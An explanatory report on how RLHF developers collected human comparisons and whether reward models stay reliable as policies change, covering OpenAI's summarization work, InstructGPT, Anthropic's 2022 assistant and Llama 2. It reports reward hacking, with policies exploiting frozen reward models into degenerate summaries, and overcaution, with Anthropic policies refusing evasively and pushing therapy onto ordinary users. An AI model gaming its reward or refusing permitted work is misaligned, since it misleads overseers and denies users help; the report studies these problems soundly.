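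In the last addition, 15,074 of the 17,564 new comparisons included at least one summary optimized against the third reward model. Nearly half of the new comparisons (8,293) were between two summaries from the same trained policy, either one at 9.4 nats or one at 19. This was the first time in the project that people judged large numbers of summaries from policies that had moved far from their starting point.

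Stiennon and colleagues had no fixed plan for which policies to sample from. They chose what seemed best at the time, and thought that a simpler, more systematic procedure would probably give the same results. They also improved the training settings and cleaned the data along the way, so any of these changes might explain an improvement in the reward model.

Labelers' criteria can shift over a long project, so the OpenAI researchers checked for this. Most batches included comparisons between an imitation model's summaries and human-written ones, and a change in labelers' choices on these pairs would have indicated that their criteria had shifted. The results stayed about constant, so the researchers could combine old and new comparisons in one training set.

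The project included no test comparing one batch of labels with several batches of the same total size. Such a test would have required about 65,000 more human comparisons, all of summaries from the starting models, and another policy trained on them. This would have taken a lot of labor and computing, since the existing labels had taken thousands of hours of work and one reinforcement learning run with the larger model used about 320 GPU-days (one specialized processor running for 320 days). The only test in these two projects with equal numbers of human labels is therefore the noisy one from 2019, which compared offline with continuous label collection.

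### Training too far against one reward model

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy can train against a reward model that never changes. They trained a range of policies against the smaller version of the third reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

With a strong penalty, the policies stayed close to their starting point and people liked their summaries better than before. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's predictions kept rising, but people's preferences lagged behind and then fell. Eventually, higher scores went with worse summaries. The best summaries had scored about as high as the top 1% of human-written ones, according to OpenAI, and optimizing beyond that level made the summaries worse.

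The most extreme policy ended 250 nats from its starting point, which means that each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 48-token summary was typically about 180 times as likely as before. The final policy of the same size, at 18 nats, made each token only about one and a half times as likely. At 250 nats, the summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a rude demand for a change of policy. Summaries of posts about a landlord, a roommate and a girlfriend used much the same phrases. They still gave a rough idea of each post, so the reward model still favored summaries that matched the subject, but it failed to penalize bad writing, which was probably rare in the summaries it was trained on.

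This is the clearest evidence from the two projects that a batch of comparisons can stop being useful as training continues. It is also evidence that some drift is tolerable, because policies improved at first without new labels. A developer who had a good estimate of the peak could stop training there and collect no more labels. But Stiennon and colleagues located the peak by asking people to judge summaries from the trained policies. This took fewer human judgments than retraining a reward model, but it still required some after training had begun.

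The paper includes the curve only for the third reward model, so nobody knows how far the last batch of labels moved the peak. Two of the policies would have made a good test. They had the same size, starting model and penalty, and ended at similar distances from the starting model (19 and 18 nats), but one was trained against the third reward model and the other against the fourth. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison of the two by labelers.

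Some faults remained after the last batch of labels. Many posts in the data ask for advice, usually about relationships, and a good summary of such a post often ends with a question. The researchers took human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to each. The smaller final reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two thirds of the time. The over-optimized summaries, which end in pleas for help, look like an extreme form of the same mistake. The larger final reward model, trained on the same comparisons, scored the original summary higher about three quarters of the time, so it had apparently learned the distinction without more labels.

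The reward models also favored longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. The policies wrote summaries as long as the rules allowed, but a 48-token cap limited the harm from this bias. A fixed limit can replace some new labels, at least for a fault that developers already know about.

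### How long the comparisons stayed useful

The Reddit labels were also useful for news. Without further training, the larger policy wrote news summaries that people rated 5.25 out of 7 on average. Human-written summaries averaged 5.54 but were nearly twice as long. On pairs of news summaries, the reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). The result is evidence that comparisons collected on one subject can be useful on another. But both summaries in each pair came from an imitation model, so it doesn't show whether the reward model stays reliable under heavy optimization.

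A closer test used pairs of summaries from the trained policy itself. The final reward model agreed with labelers on 62% of them, down from 70% on pairs from the imitation model of the same size. This drop alone doesn't show that the reward model was going out of date, because agreement between labelers also fell, from 71% to 60%. The trained policy's summaries were mostly good, which made it harder to choose between two of them. By this measure, the reward model was about as reliable as a single person. ROUGE was no better than chance on these pairs.

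The 62% is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the reward model's training data already included thousands of comparisons from policies about as far from their starting point as this one, so the test summaries were not a new kind of input. Second, both summaries in each pair came from the same policy. If training had introduced a general fault, both would probably have it, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The reward model could therefore rank a policy's summaries well even as their overall quality fell.

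More labels of the same kind brought small gains. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, the three doublings from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 added a little over 3 points, and gaining another point would have required about 64,000 more comparisons. By then, using a larger model was probably a better way to improve accuracy.

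Average accuracy can understate the value of new labels, though. A few hundred comparisons that expose a fault in the policy's latest outputs could stop the policy from exploiting it, yet hardly change accuracy on a test set where that fault is rare. The strongest reason to collect a new batch is therefore that its comparisons come from the latest outputs, and the test of data size did not examine the effect of that.

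Researchers have since used the released comparisons to train models that didn't exist when people made the comparisons. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole procedure with Pythia, an openly available family of language models. They collected no new human labels and fitted each reward model with a single pass through OpenAI's released training set, which by their count has 92,858 comparisons, more than the 2020 paper reported. Their policies with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters beat the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released, and their larger policies did better than their smaller ones, as in the original work.

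This result is more encouraging than the 2018 Atari test, in which new agents exploited frozen reward models in three of nine games. Huang and colleagues refitted the reward models instead of reusing old ones, and their policies started from competent imitation models and trained under a KL penalty. However, the summaries were judged by GPT-3.5 rather than by people, and the winning policies were larger than the one they beat. The old labels also came from several rounds of collection. In later rounds, OpenAI's labelers compared thousands of summaries from policies as far as 19 nats from their starting point, and anyone who reuses the data benefits from that work.

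## InstructGPT, 2022: close to a single round

OpenAI's next large project is the best evidence that developers can finish most of their labeling before reinforcement learning starts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to follow written instructions of nearly any kind. They built three versions of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Most of the comparisons they collected were of responses from models trained only to imitate people's writing, never against a reward model.

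### The three datasets

About 40 contractors did the labeling. Each stage of training had its own set of prompts.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Written responses |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

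The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate responses written by labelers. Labelers then ranked several responses to the same prompt from best to worst, and the team trained the reward model on these rankings.

A full reinforcement learning run lasted 256,000 episodes, or about eight responses per prompt, compared with 2 million episodes in the 2019 experiments. Labelers had ranked between 133,000 and 299,000 responses for the reward model's training set. The reward model therefore scored about as many responses in a single run as people had already read, and it saved labeling only because it was reused. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of all three sizes. They also used its scores to choose the final version of each imitation model, which would otherwise have required more human ratings.

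### How many comparisons a ranking contains

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues say the number of pairs was "an order of magnitude" larger than the number of prompts, which suggests a total nearer the bottom of that range. They also dropped ties.

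These totals overstate how many decisions the labelers made. A labeler who ranks nine responses makes eight decisions between neighboring responses, and those settle the other 28 pairs. Counted this way, the labelers made between about 100,000 and 266,000 decisions, still more than the 65,000 comparisons in the summarization project. Usually only one labeler saw each prompt, so a labeler who misread the prompt could get many of its pairs wrong at once.

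The overlap between pairs caused the reward model to overfit, meaning that it learned the particular responses in the training set at the expense of patterns that would apply to new ones. Training adjusts a network after each batch of data. The team at first shuffled all the pairs together, so a response from a ranking of nine could appear in eight different batches, and the model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

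The team fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, and the training program averages the loss over the 36 pairs and adjusts the model once. This takes much less computation than scoring both responses in every pair separately, and it made the reward model more accurate on rankings it had not trained on. Because of the averaging, a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four. The 33,000 prompts are therefore a better measure of the dataset's size than the 1.2 million pairs.

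### How many rounds there were

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers can keep repeating the labeling and training steps, which would be batched collection. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the imitation models, "with some coming from our PPO policies" (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they used).

The appendices give neither the number of rounds nor the share of comparisons that came from PPO policies. But there must have been more than one round, because a PPO policy needs a reward model to train against. The team had therefore fitted at least one reward model and trained at least one policy before labelers finished ranking. They then trained the final reward model in a single pass over the whole training set, including the comparisons that came from PPO policies. The labeling instructions also changed during the project as the researchers worked out what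 they wanted to measure.

Gathering the prompts had taken an earlier round of training and release. Customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT model, which was trained by imitation alone. OpenAI put that model on its API, a paid service for sending prompts to its models, in January 2021, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The researchers then collected prompts from customers who tried it in the Playground, the service's web page for experiments. These customers supplied 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of the prompts for reinforcement learning.

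This made scoring easier for the reward model, because it had trained on the same kind of requests that the policy later answered. Only changes in the responses could cause distribution shift. A developer who labels only once, before releasing anything, has to guess what people will ask.

### Results, and a test with new labelers

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

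GPT-3 had neither demonstrations nor a reward model, so these comparisons combine the effects of both. The largest imitation model is a better baseline because it had learned from demonstrations but not from rankings. InstructGPT beat it about 73% of the time. A reward model fitted mostly to imitation models' responses could therefore be used to train a policy clearly better than those models.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, testing each model on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of left-out labelers 69.6% of the time. (An appendix swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward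 model could predict a new labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler could.

As a check, the team also hired labelers who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. These new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers.

The five-group test is good evidence that a developer doesn't need to collect new labels every time the labelers change. But it tested new people on the same mixture of responses, most of which came from imitation models, so it did not test for distribution shift. A reward model could pass the five-group test and still give high scores to a new pattern in the policy's responses that every labeler dislikes. Testing for that would have required measuring the reward model's accuracy on responses from the final policy, as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries.

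### What the KL penalty contributed

Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty to limit over-optimization, with β set at 0.02. If training makes each token in a 200-token response 1.5 times as likely as under the starting policy, the penalty subtracts about 1.6 points from the response's reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1.6-point lead means that a person would choose the response about 83% of the time, so the policy gains from such a change only if the reward model predicts a preference at least that strong.

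The team varied β and asked labelers to rate the resulting policies. Ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. With β at 2, the response in the example would lose 162 points, so the policy could barely change. With β at 0, nothing in the reward kept the policy near the responses that people had ranked. Over-optimization would explain the poor ratings at 0, but the researchers did not establish the cause. The labels seem to have been good enough only for a policy that stayed fairly close to its starting point.

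The runs were also short. On the smallest model, the team found no benefit in training beyond 256,000 episodes. The team didn't report how far the final policies had moved in nats, so it's hard to compare InstructGPT with the summarization policies.

### Would more rounds have helped?

Nobody knows whether a single round of labeling would have worked as well as several, because Ouyang and colleagues did not compare them. They could have done so without collecting any more rankings, by training one reward model without the comparisons of PPO policies' responses and another without an equal number of comparisons of imitation models' responses. People would then have had to judge only the two policies trained with these reward models. If the policies had performed equally well, the case for a single round would be much stronger.

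The final InstructGPT model hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed the unknown factors at length before it described the likely damage. The researchers had told labelers to reward modesty about uncertain claims, and they suspected that this caused the hedging. More rankings under the same instructions would probably not have fixed it, just as continual labeling did not stop the 2019 policies from copying.

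InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, probably because few of its training prompts contained a false premise. Ouyang and colleagues thought that adversarial data collection, in which people search for inputs that make the model fail, could greatly reduce both faults. People can only do this with a trained model, so it amounts to another round of data collection.

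### OpenAI's practice after InstructGPT

OpenAI reused the InstructGPT labels. In January 2022, it made InstructGPT models the default on its API. According to a footnote in the announcement, these were updated versions trained on the same human feedback data with a slightly different method. The forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* points out that the API models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 did not go through RLHF as the paper describes it. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* says text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate human demonstrations and highly scored model responses. A model that imitates a fixed set of good responses has no reward to exploit, so such reuse is weak evidence that a reward model stays reliable. According to Scale AI, OpenAI returned to reinforcement learning against a reward model with text-davinci-003.

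To collect new rankings for ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. OpenAI (2022) reported "several iterations of this process" but gave no number or schedule, whereas Anthropic's researchers were retraining with new comparisons every week that year. Only about 8% of the customer prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model were chat, so OpenAI needed data for what was largely a new task. The new rankings therefore don't prove that the old ones had gone out of date. OpenAI also reused the InstructGPT dataset, converting it into dialogues and mixing it with new demonstrations.

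After several iterations, ChatGPT was still often wordy and overused certain phrases. OpenAI blamed this partly on over-optimization and partly on trainers' preference for longer answers that look more thorough.

With GPT-4, OpenAI aimed some of its new labeling at known weaknesses. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes rankings from labelers who deliberately tried to get around the model's intended behavior. OpenAI also gathered ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, and collected more labeled comparisons to train its reward models against such errors. Users could flag those answers only because an earlier model was already in use.

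GPT-4 produced some of the later comparisons. For tasks where the answer should rely only on text the user supplied, GPT-4 wrote a response, listed anything in it that was made up, and rewrote it without those parts. If a final check found nothing made up in the rewrite, the original and the rewrite became a comparison for the reward model. For refusals, OpenAI added a separate reward from a GPT-4 classifier that followed rules written by people. OpenAI also rewrote some of the reward model's older training data that conflicted with those rules.

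That conflict shows how labels can go out of date when a developer's standards change, even if the policy's outputs stay the same. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when ranking training responses, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. OpenAI's 2024 article *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* acknowledges that a change in safety policy can make existing feedback obsolete and require new data. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add that changes in a model's abilities and in how people use it may also force developers to add or relabel data, at considerable cost. OpenAI instead wrote the desired behavior down as rules, which its staff can revise without another round of rankings.

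In June 2024, OpenAI still called collecting people's comparisons of ChatGPT responses "a key part of RLHF". The comparisons were becoming harder to make because the model's mistakes were more subtle. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of ChatGPT's code for trainers to read. Trainers who reviewed code with its help did better than those without it 60% of the time, and OpenAI was starting to build similar models into its labeling process. CriticGPT also depended on human labeling, since trainers had inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code by hand and then compared critiques to see which ones caught them.

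## Anthropic's assistant, 2022: retraining with new comparisons every week

Most of OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT compared responses from imitation models, while researchers at the AI company Anthropic collected new comparisons of responses from their latest policies about once a week. They did this because their reward models were less reliable on high-scoring responses, where a policy could exploit them more easily, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They attributed the problem to having too few human comparisons of responses that good.

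Labelers typed whatever they liked to the assistant, a chatbot, then received two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters. The researchers picked labelers for the quality of their writing rather than their choices, and later found that they and the labelers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarization project.

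### Where the reward models were weakest

A reward model is well calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring response as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, which is 88% of the time when its score is 2 points higher. Anthropic's reward models for helpfulness were very well calibrated on ordinary pairs they had not trained on. But when the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because two good responses are hard to tell apart and tend to have similar scores. The rest came from having few such pairs to learn from, and new comparisons can fix that shortage.

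*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later showed mathematically that a reward model's errors do more damage among the best outputs than elsewhere. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the factor for an output that scores 1 is about 148 times the factor for one that scores 0.5. The trained policy therefore writes mostly top-scoring outputs, and the reward model's ranking of mediocre ones hardly matters. In the paper's calculations, a reward model that ranked only the best outputs in the wrong order looked acceptable while the policy stayed close to its starting point, but the policy's win rate collapsed as it moved further away. A reward model that ranked just the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate distances from the starting point.

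The calculations assume that a reward model's mistakes depend only on how good an output is. Real reward models' mistakes also depend on particular features of the output, such as length, so the calculations cover only part of the problem. They do support Anthropic's choice of where to collect new labels.

### The split-data test

The direct way to test whether a reward model still works is to have people compare the policy at different points in training, but this is slow and requires new labels. Bai and colleagues also used a quicker check that relied on existing labels. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model's scores and had the other score the policy's responses without affecting the training. Because absolute scores are meaningless, they subtracted each model's average score on held-out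 examples before comparing the two.

If the policy is improving, both reward models' scores should rise together, but if it is exploiting quirks that one model picked up from its half of the data, that model's score should rise above the other's. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 responses. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores.

Each reward model had learned from roughly 70,000 comparisons, so the policy had written only about two responses per comparison when the scores separated. In the 2019 style tasks, policies wrote 400 texts per label. The separation means that one score has become inflated, but responses can still be improving at that point, so it doesn't show that new labels are needed immediately.

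The researchers ran the test with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more reliable. When small policies trained against reward models of their own size, they eventually scored poorly on the largest reward model. A developer can therefore gain some reliability by training a larger reward model on the same labels.

Bai and colleagues warned that the test was not conclusive, because both reward models might fail in the same way. In the houseplant example, neither half of the data would contain long lists, so both reward models would give the twelve-tip answer a high score. Because the test only detects errors that depend on which comparisons a reward model was trained on, it misses errors about outputs that nobody compared.

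Later work found both kinds of error. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar outputs could give very different scores during policy training. A policy could raise its score from one reward model without raising its score from another trained on the same data. Combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all of them made some of the same mistakes. For that reason, agreement in a split-data test is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable than disagreement is that they aren't.

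### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

The same experiments turned up a regularity. For much of training, the policy's average score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy:

average score gained ≈ c √KL

The constant c was about the same for policies of different sizes when the same reward model trained and scored them. If a policy has gained 1 point at 4 nats, the formula predicts a total gain of 2 points at 16 nats and 3 points at 36.

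Bai and colleagues explained this by considering a small change to the policy. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers to a question half the time, and the better answer scores 1 and the other 0. Raising the better answer's probability from 50% to 55% adds 0.05 to the average score and moves the policy 0.005 nats. Raising it to 60% adds twice as much to the score, 0.10, but moves the policy four times as far, 0.020 nats.

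The KL divergence between two identical policies is zero, its lowest possible value, so for small changes to the policy it grows with the square of the change. The average score grows in direct proportion to the change, because nobody had yet trained the starting policy to maximize it. The gain in score is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

Bai and colleagues inferred that most of their training made only small changes to the policy. They suggested that such changes might mainly focus the policy on things it could already do, without teaching it new skills. They also made what they called a bolder guess, that the relation might be an upper limit on how much reward a policy can gain at a given distance.

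Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a limit of this form. It holds if extreme scores are no more common among the starting policy's outputs than under a bell curve:

average score gained ≤ √(2σ² KL)

Here σ measures how widely the starting policy's scores are spread. If σ is 1, no training method can gain more than 4 points at a distance of 8 nats. If the scores follow a bell curve exactly, the best possible policy reaches this limit at every distance, large or small. The square-root relation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's policies changed only slightly.

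The relation matters for labels because each additional point of reward moves the policy farther from the labeled outputs than the last one did. In the example above, going from 1 point to 2 takes 12 nats, and going from 2 to 3 takes 20. The limit also applies to the reward model's score. Mroueh showed that the gain in true quality falls further short when the reward model overrates outputs far from the starting policy.

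Anthropic's researchers only weakly penalized their policies for diverging from the initial model. They set the coefficient of the KL penalty, β, at 0.001, a twentieth of a typical value for InstructGPT. Even at a divergence of 100 nats, the penalty averaged only 0.1 points, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be entirely unnecessary. They therefore had to rely mostly on new comparisons to limit problems that a stronger KL penalty might have prevented.

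### How the weekly rounds worked

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in batches, though they called their procedure "online". They trained the best policy they could, then had labelers chat with it and compare its responses. They added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones, trained new reward models on the full set, and used those models to train new policies. Each round took about a week, and the rounds continued for about five weeks. Meta later collected comparisons in weekly batches for its Llama 2 chatbot.

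The researchers retrained both the reward models and the policies from scratch in every round. A new policy therefore didn't start with behaviors that an older one had learned by exploiting a faulty reward model, while the comparisons that exposed those behaviors stayed in the data. Keeping the old comparisons seems to have been wise, because *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that combining the data from all rounds greatly improved results as measured by the true standard.

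Policies trained by reinforcement learning tend to give less varied responses, and comparing two nearly identical responses provides little information. The researchers therefore often deployed several policies at once, drawn from different points in a training run and from earlier weeks. They also used labelers' choices between versions to see which was better, so the same comparisons served for training and for measuring progress.

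The weekly rounds were the last of three stages of data collection. The stage before them used best-of-N sampling, which Bai and colleagues called rejection sampling, usually with N = 16. The starting model throughout was context-distilled, meaning it had learned to behave as if its input always began with sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Stage | Source of most responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
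|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-N picks from that model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | Policies from the weekly rounds | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a reward model trained on data from all three stages and tested on comparisons left out of its training. Accuracy fell from stage to stage, and Bai and colleagues concluded that better responses are harder to tell apart. The same reward model gave higher scores to the later responses, which fits this explanation. But the later labels may also have been noisier. Some labelers had done the task many times, and the researchers discouraged repetition, so the conversations may have become more unusual.

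This reward model had also trained on the new comparisons, so the 67% isn't evidence that the old ones had gone out of date. To measure whether they had, the researchers would have had to train a reward model only on the base data and test it on the online comparisons.

### An experiment with equal numbers of comparisons

Labelers clearly preferred the policy from the weekly rounds to one trained on the first two stages alone. Bai and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in this result. The newer policy relied on about 20% more comparisons and used better training settings.

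They therefore ran a controlled experiment, using only helpfulness data. They fitted one reward model to the base dataset of about 44,000 comparisons and another to a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings, and had labelers compare snapshots of the two policies throughout training. Labelers "clearly preferred" the policy trained with the mixture, though Bai and colleagues plotted the difference in ratings without stating a win rate.

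The two reward models had the same amount of data and differed only in which outputs people had compared, so more data can't explain this result. The experiment is a better test than the 2017 one with robots and Atari games, because the base comparisons came from a competent chatbot instead of an agent that had learned nothing. It also used human labels and human judges. The 2019 summarization test had a noisy result in the same direction, and together the two experiments are good evidence that comparisons of improved outputs are more useful than further comparisons of the starting model's outputs.

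The stages also differed in other ways. Anthropic's pool of labelers changed over time, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved, so the later labels may have been better. The researchers also trained the two policies on somewhat different prompts, taking them from each dataset's own conversations and adding machine-written ones. They did only one run of each kind, and training runs can vary a good deal.

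The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of the stage before them. A third of the mixture was best-of-N comparisons, which developers can collect without training a policy. At N = 16, the picked responses are at most about 1.8 nats from the starting model. If these comparisons produced most of the improvement, one extra batch would have been nearly as good as five weeks of retraining. Training on a mixture of only base and best-of-N data would have settled this, but Bai and colleagues reported no such run.

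The result also does not show that a developer with 44,000 labels in total would get the same gain by spreading them over three stages. Anthropic's best-of-N stage used a reward model fitted to the whole base dataset, and the weekly policies relied on even more data. A developer starting with only 15,000 comparisons would have a weaker reward model and would probably get less useful outputs to label in the next stage.

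The experiment is evidence about which outputs to label. Because people labeled every comparison in both datasets, it did not test whether a language model could have labeled the later outputs equally well.

Policies trained on a single batch of comparisons, without any data from the weekly rounds, were still much better than the context-distilled models they started from. Even policies less than a fiftieth the size of the largest model improved, although nearly all the comparisons were between that model's responses.

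### The gap between predicted and actual preferences

Even with new comparisons, the reward model was not fully reliable. Labelers compared snapshots of the final policies from different points in training, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings. A one-point difference in reward corresponds to a difference of about 174 Elo points. Labelers generally preferred later snapshots, but the improvement was considerably smaller than the reward model's scores predicted.

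Bai and colleagues attributed a significant part of this gap to distribution shift, though they gave no percentage. The shift was in the conversations and had little to do with old labels. When the researchers measured the predicted scores, the policy wrote only the final response in a conversation that other models had produced. In the labelers' tests, the snapshots being compared wrote every response from the first turn. The reward model's predictions came closer to the labelers' ratings when it scored those live conversations instead.

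The researchers also checked whether the reward model ranked responses correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. They recalculated the ratings using only which response the model scored higher, and the results changed little. The remaining gap reflected disagreement between the reward model and people about which response was better, even though the training data included comparisons from recent policies.

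### Refusals that more comparisons would not have fixed

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message. If a user expressed the slightest displeasure, these policies recommended therapy or other professional help. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized the policies for harmlessness and trained them too little for helpfulness.

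The scores were consistent with that diagnosis. On prompts meant to provoke harm, the policy's responses scored near the top of the range in the harmlessness comparisons, where the reward model had little data. On ordinary prompts, the scores were well within the range of the helpfulness comparisons. By the reasoning behind the weekly rounds, the solution would have been to collect more harmlessness comparisons of the policy's latest responses.

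Bai and colleagues considered this and saw why it wouldn't work. If labelers judge only which response is less harmful, "I can't answer that" is almost impossible to beat. A policy learns it easily, and further comparisons would reward it again. The researchers wanted the assistant to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. But labelers had chosen the more harmful response at each turn, and the conversation had continued from that response, so after the first turn the data contained almost no examples of a good reply to someone with bad intentions.

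The researchers partly fixed the problem without new labels by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also planned a fuller fix, in which labelers would choose the best response instead of the worst. This would require new human comparisons because labelers would be answering a different question, rather than because the policy had changed.

That December, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic traced the refusals to labelers who had rewarded evasive answers. In new tests, they told labelers to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness scores of a policy trained on the old human comparisons fell late in training, probably because the policy was becoming more evasive. They then replaced the human harmlessness labels with AI labels but kept human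 comparisons for helpfulness.

Helpfulness labels also missed some errors. Anthropic told labelers to reward honesty, but the researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and labelers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. In one conversation about the origin of the word "gaol", the policy made small mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to notice. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback no longer penalizes errors properly once they become subtle enough. Collecting new comparisons from the same labelers every week would not fix this problem.

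Anthropic was still using people's comparisons in 2026. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas quotes, lists "preference selection" among paid workers' tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the later model Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for reinforcement learning and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It doesn't give the number of comparisons, the share made by people or how often the company collects new ones.

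## Llama 2 and its successors, 2023 to 2026

Meta collected comparisons for 14 weeks while it trained Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot built on its Llama 2 language model, whereas Anthropic's weekly rounds had lasted about five weeks. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in total, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic's three stages had produced. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta gathered and used them.

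### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta first trained Llama 2 to imitate answers written by human labelers, and stopped collecting new ones after 27,540. When the researchers checked 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as the labelers', so Meta put more of its labeling effort into comparisons between model answers.

For each comparison, a labeler wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose the better one. The labeler also rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure". The responses came from different variants of the model, which made them more diverse. Labelers judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, and for safety they concentrated on prompts meant to provoke harmful responses.

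The first batch had 5,561 comparisons, the seventh had 84,388 and the last had 249,356. The batches grew because Meta kept adding labelers, who also got faster with practice. The first seven batches supplied only a fifth of the total. Researchers had lowered the labeling rate during training in the Atari games and the 2019 text experiments, but Meta's weekly rate rose about 45-fold.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals sometimes conflict. Before it had enough labels of its own, it trained its first reward models on comparisons that other organizations had published. It later kept those comparisons in the training data because they did no measurable harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit.

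It's hard to tell how much human work the reward models saved at this scale. Part of the training used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm also used for InstructGPT. Each PPO run had 200 to 400 steps with 512 responses per step, so the reward models scored at most about 205,000 responses in a run. People made more comparisons than that in the final week of labeling. The reward models also scored responses for best-of-N sampling, probably many more than for PPO, but Touvron and colleagues gave no total.

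### Why Meta collected new labels before each round

Touvron and colleagues wrote that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chatbot improves and its responses change. They therefore gathered comparisons of the latest version's responses before each new round of training.

The Llama 2 team did not measure this fall in accuracy, but cited a 2020 paper by Thomas Scialom, who also worked on Llama 2, and colleagues. The team could have measured it by testing each old reward model on later batches, since they set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing.

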